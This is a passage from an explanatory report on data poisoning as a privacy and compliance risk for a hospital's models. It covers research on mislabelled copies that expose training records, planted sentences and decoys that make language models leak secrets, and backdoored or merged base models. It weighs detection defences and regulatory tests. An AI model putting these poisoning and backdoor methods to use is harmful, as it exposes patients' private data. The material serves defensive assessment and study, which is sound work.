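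The false-positive rates in this example, 24 per cent for an ordinary model and 0.05 per cent for a poisoned one, come from experiments in *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022).

### Why mislabelled copies expose the true record

An attacker could make a model memorise a record by adding more copies of it, but this would not help with membership inference, because the model would be confident about the record whether or not the hospital's own copy was in the set. The attacker needs the hospital's copy to affect that confidence as much as possible.

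The simplest example is a model that labels an image by a vote among the five most similar images in its training set. Suppose an attacker has a woman's X-ray, which shows pneumonia, and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. The attacker adds four copies to the training set, two labelled "pneumonia" and two labelled "healthy", and a fifth, very slightly altered, labelled "healthy". The attacker then has the model label the original X-ray, and the result shows for certain whether the hospital trained on it. If the hospital's copy is in the set, the five closest matches are the five identical images, and "pneumonia" wins three to two. If it isn't, the altered image takes the fifth place, and "healthy" wins three to two.

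For neural networks, which don't work by voting, Tramèr and colleagues added only mislabelled copies, all with the same wrong label. These teach the network to give the record that label. If the true record is also in the set, it contradicts the copies and becomes an outlier. Its error is large, so it changes the parameters much more than it would without the copies. For example, networks trained without the copies were at least 99.98 per cent confident that one photograph showed a ship, whether or not it was in the training set. With 16 mislabelled copies, their confidence was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent if the true record was in the set, and at most 2.4 per cent if it was not. Any confidence above 2.4 per cent therefore showed that the true record was in the set.

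The researchers used a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, trained each network on a random half, and chose 250 photographs as targets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, eight mislabelled copies of each target raised the true-positive rate from 7 to 59 per cent, and a single copy multiplied it by 1.75. In a similar collection with 100 classes, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 22 to 69 per cent.

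Poisoning increased the risk most for the records that had been safest. Four mislabelled copies raised the attack's true-positive rate from 0.1 to 43 per cent for the 5 per cent of photographs that were originally hardest to attack. The rate for the easiest 5 per cent was already 73 per cent and hardly changed. So a patient with a common condition cannot count on being protected by having a file that resembles thousands of others.

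Ordinary testing might reveal a large attack of this kind, since poisoning all 250 targets at once reduced the networks' accuracy from 92 to 88 per cent. But an attacker interested in one patient would need only about eight records, which would probably have no visible effect. Poisoning also reduced the computation needed for a good attack, which otherwise required the attacker to train many networks of their own for comparison. With 16 copies per target, applying a single confidence threshold to every photograph achieved a true-positive rate of 43 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent without poisoning. The attacker did not need the exact photograph, because a similar one worked almost as well.

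Tramèr and colleagues also tested the attack on personal data, using a census table of 48,842 people. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The attacker knew everything in a person's row except gender and tried to infer it by adding as many as 16 copies of the row to the training data. All the copies had the wrong income label, and half listed the person as male and half as female. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 1 to 30 per cent. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other details, but with four or more copies it did better.

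Another version of the attack needs no particular target. Suppose two hospitals train a model together, using cryptography so that neither can see the other's records. A dishonest hospital that supplies half the data could give all its records the same label, which would make many of the other hospital's records outliers. In the photograph test, this raised the true-positive rate across all the honest party's records from 9 to 16 per cent. The cryptography does not prevent this attack, because the dishonest hospital follows the protocol and manipulates only the data it supplies.

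Limiting how much any one record can contribute to the total error largely stopped the attack on chosen records, and differential privacy would do so more rigorously. But a moderate limit had no effect on the attack on all records.

### Facts about a group

Poisoning can also expose facts about a group. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn what share of the training records have some characteristic. Suppose an attacker wants to know how many of the lender's 10,000 borrowers are self-employed, and adds 1,000 invented self-employed borrowers who all defaulted. If the lender has only 300 real ones, the invented ones outnumber them and the model will tend to refuse self-employed applicants. If it has 3,000, most of whom repaid, the model will tend to approve them. The attacker could submit a few test applications to see which number is closer to the truth.

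*Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) tested attacks of this type on census data and on emails from Enron, the bankrupt American energy company. The attacker, who could see only the model's predicted labels, achieved accuracy above 90 per cent but had to control 9 to 10 per cent of the training data. The attack worked even for a characteristic that the researchers had added at random and that was unrelated to the model's task. The attack in *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) needed less poisoning. On census data, it had a 34 per cent higher success rate and ran 56.5 times faster. It could also estimate the exact share of records with the characteristic, or determine whether any were present.

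A percentage alone is usually not personal data, because it doesn't relate to an identifiable person. The lender might object to a competitor learning it, but that concerns trade secrets. Learning whether anyone in the data has a certain characteristic comes closer to a privacy breach. If only one family in a district has a certain inherited disease, an attacker who learns that the hospital's training set includes a patient from that district with the disease has learned something about that family.

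### Secrets in text

Language models can repeat personal data without any poisoning. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J-6B, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times with only an empty email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron messages in its training data. An attacker using this method has little control over whose data the model repeats.

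Poisoning can make secrets in the training data easier to guess. Tramèr and colleagues hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of a small language model, then ranked all one million possible numbers by the probability the model assigned them. Poisoning cut the median number of guesses needed to find the right number from 9,018 to 230. However, the attacker had to choose the text that came just before the secret and plant 64 copies of that text with a false ending.

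*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that requires much less knowledge. In its example, a company fine-tunes a language model on its staff's emails, one of which contains somebody's card number. Beforehand, the attacker plants a few dozen harmless-looking sentences, each ending in an invented number. Training on these makes the model more likely to memorise other numbers in similar positions, including the real one when it appears later. The attacker then gives the finished model the beginning of a similar text and lets it continue.

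In the basic test, the attacker knew nothing about the text around the secret. After training on 50 planted sentences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced all 12 digits in about 10 per cent of runs, and it never did so without poisoning. In another test, the attacker knew only that the secret would follow a short biography, and planted biographies of the American statesman Alexander Hamilton. This raised the success rate to about 40 per cent, and the best variants reached 80 per cent. Larger models leaked more, and secrets that appeared twice leaked more often. Removing duplicates from the training text did not stop the attack, because the attacker could make every planted sentence different.

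The attack worked only if the planted sentences came before the secret and the attacker queried the model fairly soon after it trained on the secret. The model often produced the number after 400 further training steps on other text, but never after 1,000. A company would probably be safe from this version of the attack if training continued for much more than 1,000 steps after the sensitive email.

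*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates on more models. The attacker plants decoys, records with the same wording as the target but random numbers in place of the secret. Each decoy starts with a short sequence of computed words, so that training on it makes the decoy numbers less likely after the target's wording. Training on the real record makes the true number more likely. The true number then stands out from everything near it, as the correctly labelled photograph did among its mislabelled copies.

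Researchers tested nine language models with between 82 million and 13 billion parameters, using 100 invented secrets and 100 decoys for each. They counted a secret as exposed if the model had more than a one in ten chance of producing it when prompted, which gives an attacker with ten tries about a two-thirds chance of getting it. Without poisoning, at most 15 per cent of the secrets were exposed. With poisoning, the figure was 86 per cent according to their paper's introduction and up to 100 per cent according to its results section. The models' scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. In a trial with a single secret, 50 decoys had little effect, and 500 or 1,000 worked less well than 100, so adding more decoys does not always strengthen the attack.

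The researchers also tested models that answer questions about images, including scanned medical forms with patients' social security, card or phone numbers. These models exposed 1 to 7 per cent of the targeted secrets without poisoning and up to 98 per cent with it. In a separate test of federated learning, one of ten participants tampered with its own training, which is model poisoning. The shared language model then had a better than even chance of producing 83 to 100 per cent of the secrets that participant was targeting in the others' data.

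These figures are alarming for a hospital, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker could compute the decoys on a model of the same design. The researchers trained the language models on the data 20 times, which encourages memorisation. The largest language model, Llama 2, dates from 2023, and none of the experiments on text used a current commercial model.

### Base models that leak the buyer's data

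Even genuine hospital records can leak if the hospital fine-tunes a model that someone else has corrupted. Panda and colleagues planted 50 sentences in a model's training data about a third of the way through pretraining, then trained the model on clean text for 10,000 steps before the secret appeared. The model still reproduced the secret about 30 per cent of the time, compared with almost 10 per cent when they planted the sentences at the end of pretraining. An attacker could therefore put the sentences on a public web page and wait for a developer to collect them, but could not control who later fine-tunes the model or what data they use.

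Other attacks alter the model more directly. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) cites 2024 work by Wen and colleagues on poisoning pre-trained models to make membership inference easier. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on model merging, in which a developer combines several specialised models into one. The attacker trains a model to recall private information in response to certain instructions, then publishes it as an ordinary free download. If the hospital merges this model with one trained on clinical notes, the same instructions may make the combined model reveal personal data from the notes, or whether a given text was among them.

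*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attacker who has compromised the computers on which the hospital trains its model. The attacker can influence the training but cannot copy the records out of the hospital directly, so they install a backdoor that makes the finished model output whole training samples in response to the right queries.

Attacks that use merging or compromised training computers go beyond data poisoning, because the attacker doesn't have to change any of the hospital's records. Checking those records wouldn't reveal such an attack, so the hospital also has to find out where its base model and training software came from.

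### When a model counts as anonymous

A model can itself contain personal data, in which case the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the records. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant" for any data subject. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were not meant to have access. If the hospital wanted to give its X-ray model to clinics abroad as an anonymous product, it would have to be able to show that the model meets these conditions.

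The opinion lists attacks the hospital might test for, including membership inference, attribute inference (the method that revealed gender in the census table) and the repetition of training data. It does not mention poisoning there. But it warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested, so passing tests for the listed attacks would not be evidence that a model resists poisoning.

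Suppose the hospital tests its model in March, finds almost no leakage, and retrains it in June on new images from a partner clinic. If someone at the clinic has added mislabelled copies of one patient's X-ray, the March result doesn't apply to the new model. Repeating the test in June may not help much. In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, poisoning didn't change the leakage from photographs that nobody had targeted. If an attacker has targeted ten of the hospital's 80,000 images and the hospital tests a random sample of 1,000, the sample has about a 12 per cent chance of including any of the ten. One exposed patient would also barely change the average leakage, although the EDPB's test is about any data subject.

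Tramèr and colleagues warn that privacy audits based on average cases might underestimate the worst leakage under a small poisoning attack. The hospital could address this by poisoning a test copy of the model, targeting some patients, and measuring how much more the copy reveals about them. This would show what a poisoner could achieve, but not whether the training data had already been poisoned. Poisoning can also undermine the measurement. *What Really is a Member?* is about using poisoning to discredit membership inference.

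The hospital could reply that poisoning is not a means anyone is "reasonably likely" to use. The EDPB says this depends on objective factors such as cost, time and available technology, and it accepts that an internal model may need less testing than a public one. The hospital's argument is reasonable for a model that only its radiologists can query and that trains only on its own images. The argument is much weaker for a model that accepts images from the public and gives them answers, because any user could try the attack.

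CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the EDPB's opinion into a method for developers. CNIL expects anyone who trains a model on personal data to analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model and, in most cases, to test it with attacks that try to re-identify people. The signs it lists that such a test is needed include rare or outlying records, which models tend to memorise first, and a published attack that succeeded on a similar type of model in a comparable context.

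To reduce memorisation, CNIL suggests looking for outliers before training and removing them or grouping them with other records. That would protect a patient with a rare disease, but it could easily miss an ordinary patient whose record is an outlier only because of the mislabelled copies. CNIL also recommends removing exact and approximate duplicates, which should catch many of those copies if the software ignores labels when comparing images. Otherwise, it will treat an image labelled "healthy" and the same image labelled "pneumonia" as different records and keep both.

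CNIL says that a developer may document its compliance in a DPIA, and both authorities want to see any DPIA as part of the evidence that a model is anonymous. A hospital that claims its model is anonymous therefore has to address leakage in documents that its privacy team normally writes. If those documents rely on tests that ignore poisoning, the team may be vouching for anonymity that the tests do not establish. This is a reason to cover poisoning in the DPIA whether or not a false label counts as inaccurate personal data.

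### Who could carry out these attacks

For most of these attacks, the attacker must be able to influence the training data and later query the model. Several have further requirements, shown in the table.

| Attack | What it reveals | Poison used | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copies (Tramèr and colleagues) | Whether a record was in the training set | 8 copies per target in the main result | The target's record or a similar one, and the model's confidence in its answers |
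| Invented group members (*Property Inference from Poisoning*) | The share of records with a characteristic | 9 to 10 per cent of the training data | Only the model's predicted labels |
| Planted sentences (Panda and colleagues) | A number in somebody else's text | Tens of sentences, up to 100 in most tests | A rough idea of the surrounding text, for the higher success rates |
| Decoy records (Al Mamun and colleagues) | A number in a record with known wording | About 100 decoys per secret | The wording of the record and a model of the same design |

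The attack with mislabelled copies depends on small differences in the model's confidence, so it becomes much harder if the hospital's software shows doctors only "pneumonia" or "healthy". The attacker also needs the target's record, which rules out many attackers. Someone who already has a patient's X-ray learns only whether the hospital used it for training, which matters mainly when being in the training set reveals a diagnosis.

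The people who gain most from these attacks can add records to the training data but cannot read anyone else's. They include a partner in joint training, a patient using an app that accepts photographs, and an employee whose emails help train the company's language model along with those of colleagues. A records clerk who can edit the archive can usually read it too, and so has little need of a model to find out what it contains. A doctor whose corrections feed back into the model can also add training data and query the model, but a hospital doctor may already be able to read the files.

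For each model, the privacy team could therefore compare the list of people who can contribute training data with the list of people who can query the model. A DPIA should already contain most of both lists. Anyone who is on both but has no right to read the records is worth checking. The hospital may be able to address the overlap by hiding confidence scores or by excluding that person's contributions from the training set.

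## What checking the records can find

Supporters of checking for poisoning in a DPIA assume that somebody can find false records by inspecting the training data. Opponents can reply that such an inspection isn't reliable enough for a managing director to sign off on. Its reliability depends largely on when the attacker acted. Ordinary record-keeping can reveal almost any change made after a record arrives. Finding records that were false from the start usually takes statistical methods, which work well only against attacks that fit their assumptions.

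### Provenance, hashes, versions and logs

The simplest controls need no statistics. In *AI System Security*, an article published by CNIL, Vallet (2022) recommends documenting where training data came from and how it was collected, limiting the points at which data can enter, managing access strictly and checking integrity. Vallet links integrity checks to the accuracy principle, because nobody should alter the data in ways the system's designer did not foresee.

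When a clinic delivers images, the hospital's software could calculate a hash of each image together with its label. A hash is a short code that changes if the data does. The software would store the hashes where the archive's editors can't change them, then recalculate them before every training run and compare the results with the stored copies. The hash has to cover the label because label flipping doesn't change the image file.

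If some hashes no longer match, the hospital can compare the current version of the set with the previous one. Suppose 300 labels have changed from "pneumonia" to "healthy", and the access log shows that one account made all the changes on one Sunday night. A radiologist can then re-read 300 images instead of 80,000.

| Control | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | A delivery from an unknown source, or a source with unusually many errors | False records from a source the hospital trusts |
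| Hash | Any change since the hospital calculated the hash | Anything that was already false by then |
| Version comparison | Which entries changed, and from what to what | Records that are false in both versions |
| Access log | The account that made a change, and when | Who was really using the account |

None of these controls would expose the lender's fifty invented borrowers, or a false label that a contractor assigned on first seeing an image.

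Vallet also suggests capping the amount of data from any one region, person or internet address, mainly so that no group is over-represented. A cap helps against attacks that need a large share of the data but does little against one that needs 250 records. A 5 per cent limit, for example, would still let one clinic supply 4,000 of the hospital's 80,000 images.

### Removing records that stand out

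To find records that were false on arrival, the hospital could look for unusual ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of doing this automatically. Each method gives every record a score for how unusual it is, discards the highest-scoring 5 per cent of each class and trains the model on the rest. The simplest score is a distance:

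score = ‖x − μ‖

x is the record's entries as a list of numbers, and μ is the average of all records with the same label. The lender's software would calculate an average "repaid" file and an average "defaulted" file, then discard the files farthest from the average for their label. The other methods differ only in how they calculate the score.

| Method | Records it discards |
|---|---|
| Distance | Those far from the average record with the same label |
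| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the averages of the two classes |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on the whole set fits badly |
| Singular value decomposition | Those that do not follow the few main patterns of variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-closest neighbour |

All five methods assume that a record can't do much damage unless it looks different from the genuine ones. This was true of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which got past the defences, so the researchers designed new attacks to evade them. Against the last three methods in the table, they put the poisoned records close together, so that each had near neighbours and the model was more likely to fit them. Against the first two, which rely on averages that a few records can barely move, they searched for the most damaging records within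 the permitted distance.

By adding only 3 per cent poisoned records, about 124 messages, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3 to 24 per cent. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12 to 29 per cent. For two common types of simple classifier, copies of two distinct records can provably do as much damage as a varied set of the same size. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

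The experiment favoured the attackers, who knew the training data, the test data and the defender's procedure. The hospital would probably notice a 24 per cent error rate in ordinary testing, and a person reading the messages might notice that the words didn't form sentences. But the attacks show that passing an automatic outlier filter is weak evidence that a competent attacker hasn't poisoned the data.

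### Testing each record's effect

Another approach measures the harm a record does to the model, regardless of what the record looks like. Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter in 2008, also proposed a defence called RONI, for "reject on negative impact". The defender trains the model with and without a given record, compares the accuracy of the two versions on test records, and discards the record if including it lowers accuracy. The method assumes that one poisoned record does measurable damage and that the damage appears in the test.

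For the hospital, checking every image this way could mean training the model about 80,000 times. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues consider that much retraining infeasible for deep neural networks (*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, 2018).

The effect of one record may also be too small to measure. In Khan and Abusaqer's tests on digits, 1,600 random false labels made the random forest misclassify only 15 more of the 2,000 test images, so testing the labels one at a time would usually show no difference. The hospital could test all of one clinic's images at once by training the model without them, if it has recorded which images came from that clinic.

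Backdoors are harder for RONI to detect, because the defender has no test records that contain the trigger, and a backdoor like Khan and Abusaqer's white square hardly affects accuracy on clean images.

### Trimmed regression

For models that predict a number, such as a dose, Jagielski and colleagues designed a defence called TRIM alongside their 2018 attacks. The defender first has to state how many poisoned records to expect, p. TRIM then proceeds as follows:

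1. It fits a model to a random selection of the records, leaving out p of them.
2. It measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded value for every record in the full set.
3. It fits the model again, using all the records except the p with the largest errors.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops changing.

In the clinic example, with 98 real patients and two invented ones on 55 mg, p is 2. The first fit gives an average of at most about 6 mg. The two invented patients have by far the largest errors, so TRIM drops them and the average returns to 5 mg. The method assumes that most records are genuine and that the most damaging records fit the model worst. A false record with a plausible dose may stay in, but it will probably have little effect.

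Without a defence, the strongest attack changed the warfarin dose for three-quarters of patients by an average of 93 per cent. With the TRIM defence, the model's error was usually within 1 per cent of the error of a model trained on clean data, and up to 71 times lower than with RONI.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, if there is at most one poisoned record for every five genuine ones, the best possible trimmed model for ordinary linear regression has an error no more than 1.25 times that of the clean model. However, TRIM does not always find the best possible model, and this limit applies to a subset that may contain only 80 per cent of the genuine records, so it gives no assurance for the remaining patients.

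A hospital would also have to guess p, the number of poisoned records. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with estimates from 0 to 10 per cent and found that its success depended heavily on the estimate. TRIM left poisoned records in the data when the estimate was too low and removed useful genuine records when it was too high. It drops p records even if none are poisoned. In a clean warfarin dataset, it would drop the records of patients whose doses the model predicts worst, who could include people with a rare gene variant that affects their response to the drug.

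### Activation clustering

A reviewer can also compare records by their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network produces from a record. The last list before the answer reflects the features the network uses to produce that answer. Two poisoned images that look nothing alike may have similar activations if both contain the trigger.

Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that attacked face recognition in 2017) used this idea to search for backdoors without any verified data. They trained a network on the suspect set and collected the final activations for each training record. For each class, they reduced the activations to ten numbers per record and split the records into two clusters. This always produces two clusters, even if the data are clean, so they proposed three ways to decide whether one of them is poisoned:

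- **Size:** clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a poisoned class usually had one small cluster containing nearly all the poison.
- **Separation:** a measure called the silhouette score shows how distinct the clusters are, and it was usually higher for poisoned classes.
- **Reclassification:** the defender trains a new model without one cluster and has it label the records in that cluster. If it mostly gives them a different label, the cluster is probably poisoned. This worked best.

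The method identified poisoned images of digits with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for clustering the raw images. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. A person could also inspect the clusters. The attacker's trigger was a main topic word in one cluster of 479 film reviews.

In these tests, a large share of a class was poisoned, between 10 and 33 per cent, and the poisoned records had false labels. If 40,000 of the hospital's X-rays were labelled "healthy", 10 per cent would be 4,000 images. An attacker with 250 images would control only 0.6 per cent.

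Later results were less encouraging. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores for clean and poisoned sets overlapped, and that many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with backdoor samples. Han and colleagues tried activation clustering on four clean-label backdoors. It reduced the success rate of one from 91 to 4 per cent but hardly affected the other three, which still succeeded at least 89 per cent of the time.

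### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also used a network's internal numbers, but gave each record its own score. Their method takes all the records with one label and finds the direction in which their lists of numbers vary most. A group of poisoned records that share a trigger should lie far out in that direction. The score for record i is:

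sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Here rᵢ is the network's list of numbers for the record, r̄ is the average list for that label, and v is the direction in which these lists vary most. The dot product measures how far the record lies from the average along v. The defender removes the records with the highest scores and trains the network again.

The method assumes that the poisoned and genuine groups are far enough apart. The researchers proved that it can separate them if the gap between their averages is at least σ × √(6/ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the records with that label and σ is an upper limit on the spread within each group in any direction. That minimum is about 11 times σ with 5 per cent poison, and about 31 times σ with 250 poisoned images among 40,000. The method may still work with a smaller gap, but the proof does not cover it.

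Tran and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. When they added 250 poisoned images to one class, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 of them in the main tests. When they added 500, it left at most seven. The backdoors then stopped working almost entirely.

The algorithm also removes many genuine images. It takes one and a half times the expected number of poisoned records from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With 250 poisoned images and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are genuine.

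*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. There were 100 poisoned images among 800, and the experimenters specified which class to examine. The method flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of those was poisoned. In one test it found almost half of the poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise reports that poisoned and clean records can be hard to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. Tran and colleagues included single-pixel triggers in their successful tests, so the size of the trigger alone does not determine whether detection succeeds.

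### When a backdoor looks like a genuine pattern

Suppose the hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the margin. The mark will often appear on images of pneumonia, and the model may learn to rely on it. Suppose an attacker also adds a different mark to 250 images labelled "healthy". Both marks predict a diagnosis, and the images and labels alone do not show which one the attacker planted.

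*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that, without some information about the structure of the training data, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features, so no method can detect them in every case. A detector must therefore assume something about how backdoors differ from other features. The paper's detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which gives an attacker a reason to plant a weaker one.

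If the hospital runs one of these detectors and finds nothing, the DPIA can record only that the search found no poisoning of the kind the detector assumes, not that the data are clean. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) reports that a poisoning attack on language models survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

Information from outside the data can help. A radiographer could explain the mark from the portable machine but not the other mark. Provenance records might then show that every image with the unexplained mark came from the same clinic.

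### Comparison with verified records

A defender who has already verified some records can compare the rest with them. Most such methods need a set known to be clean. Han and colleagues list methods that require 100 to 10,000 verified images, and cite earlier work in which one poisoned image among the 100 made one detector perform worse than random selection. Such a set is hard to build when reviewers miss most clean-label poison.

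Their own method, SAGE, published in October 2026, needs far fewer verified records, but some of them must be confirmed poison. The standard test used 22 images: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones. SAGE uses a network trained on a separate dataset to measure how similar each remaining image is to the 22. The image's score is a weighted average:

score = Σ wⱼgⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(τ × similarity to verified image j)

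Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned verified images and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned image then has about 20 times the weight of a clean one, so the score is 0.67 and SAGE removes the image.

SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of three clean-label attacks without triggers. The tests used the same set of 50,000 photographs as Tran and colleagues. The table compares SAGE with other methods against one of these attacks, which succeeded 95 per cent of the time without a defence. Deep k-NN flags images whose label differs from that of most similar images. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and the researchers removed the 1,000 ranked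 lowest. EPIC drops images that appear isolated from the others during training.

| Method | Images removed | Poisoned images among them (of 500) | Genuine share of the images removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 46% | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 83% | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 40% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 99.7% | 5% |

EPIC stopped the attack as well as SAGE did, but only by discarding 40 per cent of the dataset. Discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 200 poisoned ones, more than three times as many as EPIC did. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a method found the poisoned images.

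SAGE did less well on a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. It found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though that was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 30 to 10 per cent. It also did less well against four clean-label backdoors, which still worked 13 to 46 per cent of the time after cleaning, compared with about 90 per cent or more before.

A hospital would have a more basic problem using SAGE, because it would first need confirmed examples of poison from the attack it is looking for. The method is better suited to finding the rest of an attack after an investigator has uncovered part of it. Han and colleagues warn that SAGE may perform worse on medical images, which they did not test. They also did not test it against an attacker who makes the poisoned images less alike to evade it.

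### False alarms and real patients

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose an insider has planted 250 poisoned records in a collection of one million, and the detector catches 90 per cent of poisoned records but wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones:

- **Correct flags:** 250 × 0.90 = 225
- **False alarms:** 999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 9,998
- **Share of flags that are correct:** 225 ÷ (225 + 9,998) ≈ 2 per cent

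If 250 of the hospital's 80,000 records are poisoned, the false alarms fall to about 800 and the share of flags that are correct rises to 22 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct in the larger collection, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4,400 genuine records.

Detectors look for unusual records, so the real patients' records they flag by mistake could include a disproportionate number from people with rare diseases or from small ethnic groups. If the hospital deleted everything the detector flagged, it would lose only about 1 per cent of the million records, but the model might then perform worse for those patients. The check for poisoning would therefore create a risk of discrimination for the DPIA to consider.

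If the hospital reviews the flags instead, a radiologist spending two minutes on each of the 10,223 images will need about 340 hours. Staff would open thousands of patients' records for a purpose unrelated to their care, and data protection law may limit such comparisons. The review would also miss much of the clean-label poison. Until the review is finished, the hospital could keep flagged images out of training without changing the patients' clinical files. It should also not treat a flag as evidence against whoever entered the record, since about 98 per cent of the flags are wrong.

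The detector would also miss 25 poisoned records. That may be too few to plant a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted, but it is more than enough to cause targeted errors like Alparslan's, or to expose a patient by adding mislabelled copies of their record, the method Tramèr and colleagues used.

Provenance records can make a weak detector much more useful. Suppose one clinic supplied 5,000 of the million images, including all 250 poisoned ones. The hospital would expect about 50 flags if the clinic's images were clean, but it would find about 270, so it could examine that clinic's images first. An unusual scanner or patient population could also cause a high count, so the hospital would still need to ask the clinic for an explanation. If the attacker had spread the same 250 images across 50 clinics, each would have only four or five extra flags, too few to stand out.

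## What testing the trained model can find

A hospital that cannot find false records in its X-ray collection can still test the model it trains on that collection. The first version of the DPIA is written before the model exists, so it can only make release conditional on the test results. The engineers must repeat the tests after each retraining, and some tests are too slow for a model that is retrained every Sunday.

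None of the tests in the table requires the training set, but most require more than the model's final answers. A hospital has the parameters of a model it trains itself, but usually not those of a model it rents over the internet.

| Test | What it computes | What the tester needs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The smallest pattern that makes the model give each label to almost any image | The parameters and some correctly labelled images | The suspect label and an approximate trigger |
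| Class subspace orthogonalization | How confidently the model can give a label to an input that lacks the label's usual features | The parameters and about ten clean images per label | The suspect label |
| Input perturbation | How much the model's answer varies when other images are blended into the input | Confidence scores and some clean images | Whether one particular input probably contains a trigger |
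| Comparison of models | The cases on which two or more models disagree | Each model's answers | A list of cases for a doctor to review |

### What an accuracy score leaves out

The hospital will measure accuracy anyway on images it held back from training, but a backdoor hardly affects this figure, as in Khan and Abusaqer's tests. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that recognised 1,283 people's faces. When a photograph contained a small white square, the model named the attacker's chosen person 97.2 per cent of the time. On ordinary photographs it was 97.5 per cent accurate, compared with 98.1 per cent for a clean model.

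Some attacks need no trigger. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) relabelled every training image of one class, such as aeroplanes, as another class. When tested only on the other nine classes, the poisoned models had an average accuracy of 93.0 per cent, against 93.5 per cent for clean models. But they gave the attacker's chosen label to 93.4 per cent of new images from the relabelled class.

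The equivalent for the hospital would be a batch of tuberculosis X-rays labelled "healthy" in a set meant for training a model to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs. If the test set contains no tuberculosis, the model's accuracy score can't reveal the problem. The hospital could guard against this by testing the model on other lung diseases, but it would have to think of the right one. The attack in the experiment was also very large, at about a tenth of the original training images.

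Error rates by subgroup can reveal targeted poisoning that barely changes overall accuracy. Suppose the hospital tests 2,000 images, including 40 of pneumonia patients from one district. A clean model misses the pneumonia in four of the 40, and a poisoned one misses it in 20. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points, but the miss rate for the district rises from 10 to 50 per cent. With ten such images instead of 40, the same rates would mean one miss against five, which could more easily be chance. A team that compares 100 subgroups will also find some large differences by chance. A real difference shows that the model is unsafe for those patients, but the cause may be an old scanner or too few training images rather than sabotage.

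The hospital can compare the model with an earlier version. If it trained the earlier version before a new clinic began sending images, it can run both versions on the same X-rays and look at where they disagree. If most of the disagreements concern one district, a radiologist can read those images and decide which version is right. The comparison fails if the earlier version learned from the same poisoned data. A model from another supplier is more independent, unless both suppliers used the same public dataset or adapted the same foundation model. Comparing versions on clean test images won't reveal a backdoor, although the versions may disagree later when someone uses the trigger on a real case.

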